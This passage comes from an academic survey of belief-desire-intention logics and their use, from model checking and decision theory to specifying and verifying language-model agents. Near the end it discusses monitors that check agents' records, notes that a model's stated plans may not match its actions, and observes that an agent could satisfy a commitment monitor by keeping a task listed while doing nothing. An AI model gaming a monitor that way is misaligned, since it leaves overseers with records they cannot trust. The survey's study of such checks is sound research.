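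Listing the worlds can also be impossible. de Lima and colleagues give the example of a game in which four players each hold five cards from a pack of fifty, which has about 5.5 × 10²³ possible deals. Their own model checker works from the belief bases and never lists the worlds. The problem it solves is PSPACE-complete, but in one test it took less than six seconds on a laptop to check a case with 2¹⁰⁸⁰ states, in which the question was whether each of 60 children would rather have help with tidying a room than do it alone. A large model therefore need not be an obstacle if the attitudes have a compact representation.

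Computation time is a better explanation of why agents don't reason in these logics while acting. Rao and Georgeff rule out building an agent around a theorem prover, because a proof can take arbitrarily long and the agent can't react in the meantime. They would still use a prover to study the agent's behaviour beforehand.

### What builders still had to supply

Even with a fast prover and a grounded semantics, a builder would have had to work out most of the agent's behaviour without the axioms. They constrain which goals and intentions an agent may have together, but they don't generate any. In Rao and Georgeff's 1995 cycle, two procedures generate options and choose among them, and Rao and Georgeff say they have not indicated how to make these procedures fast enough.

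Ann's program is also limited to the plans it already has, so if they cover the bridge but not the ferry, it will never choose the ferry. Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, observe that the most common BDI architectures do no planning, which seriously limits how well they cope with the unexpected. They translate the agent's beliefs and goals into a planning problem, pass it to an existing planner called Graphplan, and translate the answer back. This gives the agent the planning that Bratman considered central to intention, without using a logic of intention.

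Uncertain outcomes show most clearly what other fields had to offer. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to Ann and each drive costs 1, and that Ben opens the bridge with the same probability at both steps. The logic treats all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 alike: Ann believes E F s, doesn't believe A F s, and may intend the delivery. Decision theory tells her what to do:

| Chance that the bridge is open | Value of driving at the last step | Value of driving at the first step | Value of waiting at the first step | Best policy |
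|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 | 0.3 × 10 − 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4 | 2 | Drive, and try again after a failure |
| 5% | 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Stay at the depot |

If Ann doesn't know the probability, her program can estimate it from earlier errands, or use machine learning to find a good policy from rewards alone. A complete policy specifies an action for every situation, so a program that has one doesn't need a commitment strategy. Commitment becomes useful again when the problem is too large for the program to compute such a policy in time.

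Rao and Georgeff knew about this gap. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), they attach probabilities to the belief worlds and require, for example, that anything the agent believes inevitable has probability one. In their 1995 logic, however, they reduce all probabilities and payoffs to 0 or 1. More recent work starts from programs that maximise rewards and looks for intention in them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores how strongly such a program's behaviour points towards a goal. The program counts as committed if its score stays high from some point on and falls sharply only when it believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. This resembles a persistent goal, but the builder doesn't need the logic to make the program work.

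Some builders wanted only the logics' vocabulary. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (1998) defines messages between programs using words such as "believe" and "want", describes these terms as merely a way of viewing an agent, and says that any of the existing formal theories should do. For that purpose, the differences between Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's didn't matter.

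### The temporal logic that industry adopted

Ordinary temporal logic did come into industrial use. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking for branching time in 1981. Chip makers later adopted these methods, and in 2005 the engineering body IEEE standardised a specification language for hardware that builds on linear temporal logic.

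A typical requirement for a circuit is G(request → F grant), meaning that every request is eventually followed by a grant. "Request" and "grant" are signals on particular wires, and the circuit's design determines which state can follow which, so the semantics is grounded in the circuit itself. If the check fails, the model checker produces a run in which a request is never granted, which the engineer can use to find the fault.

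Besides the difference in grounding, few agent programs had as much money depending on a single design as chips did. A company may sell millions of copies of one chip, and a division error in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million in 1994, so chip makers had strong reasons to pay for verification. Computational difficulty doesn't separate the two cases, since satisfiability is about as hard for CTL alone as for CTL with belief and intention, and circuits also have enormous numbers of states.

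Developers can also express many requirements for agents without mentioning attitudes. Instead of requiring Ann's program to stop driving once it believes the bridge is closed, they can write G(closed → X ¬drive), where "closed" means the program has received a message about the closure. The formula with Bel is more general because it also covers cases where the program learns of the closure by radio, from a colleague or by reaching the barrier. But developers can list these cases, and anyone can check the result.

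### Agents built on language models

Many newer agents rely on large language models, which act by generating text, including calls to other programs. Their developers still use the old vocabulary, but the three papers described here use the ideas without the formal semantics. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs to the agent's memory and intentions to its plans and queued calls, and recommends commitment strategies so that the agent doesn't replan after every disturbance. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and plans are sentences in ordinary language and a trained model judges whether the beliefs imply that a plan applies. *Proactive AI* (2026) cites Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal as a reason why a conversational agent should be able both to keep and to revise the messages it plans to send.

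Evaluation is similar. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites Cohen and Levesque in a benchmark of agents' promises, but checks only whether the agent made a call that could let it keep the promise. An agent that promised a reminder at nine and set it for ten would pass, because the benchmark doesn't compare the details of the promise with those of the call. It also covers only one turn of conversation, so it can't measure persistence.

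Researchers who formally check these agents mostly use temporal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) classifies 38 studies on specifying and verifying them. Thirteen use temporal logic, and none of the categories is a logic of belief or intention. The review may have missed some work, because its search terms included "temporal logic" and "model checking" but neither "belief" nor "intention". Other recent studies fit the pattern, though. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a temporal logic with time limits to check records of agents' calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions while the model generates its output.

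Logics of strategic ability are only beginning to find practical use. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses language models to write formulas in these logics. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known use of such logics to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol, and instead uses simpler checks on individual messages.

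There is still a case for specifying these agents in terms of intention. The verified systems that Dantas and colleagues review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds. A commitment strategy covers the whole task with one rule, that the agent keeps working until it believes the task is done or impossible. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues more broadly for explicit architectures such as BDI, and for messages with fixed meanings instead of improvised natural language.

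But grounding is even harder for a language model than for an ordinary program. Developers can't inspect a list of its beliefs, and what it writes about its plans may not be what determines its actions. Nothing guarantees that its beliefs are consistent, as KD45 requires. Developers also have to get the specification right. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do better, but formulas that nest belief, intention and time are easy to get wrong in this way.

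A developer can instead state the commitment in terms of the agent's records. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system that contains a language model as impractical for now. It also describes monitors that check a conversation using temporal operators that refer to earlier points in it. Suppose a delivery agent keeps a task list. A monitor could allow it to remove a delivery only if the record already contains a receipt from the station, a cancellation by the customer or a notice that the last train has left. This rule is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but uses evidence in place of belief. It is stricter because an agent that wrongly believed it had delivered the parcel would have to keep the task. But an agent could obey the rule by leaving the delivery on its list and doing nothing about it.
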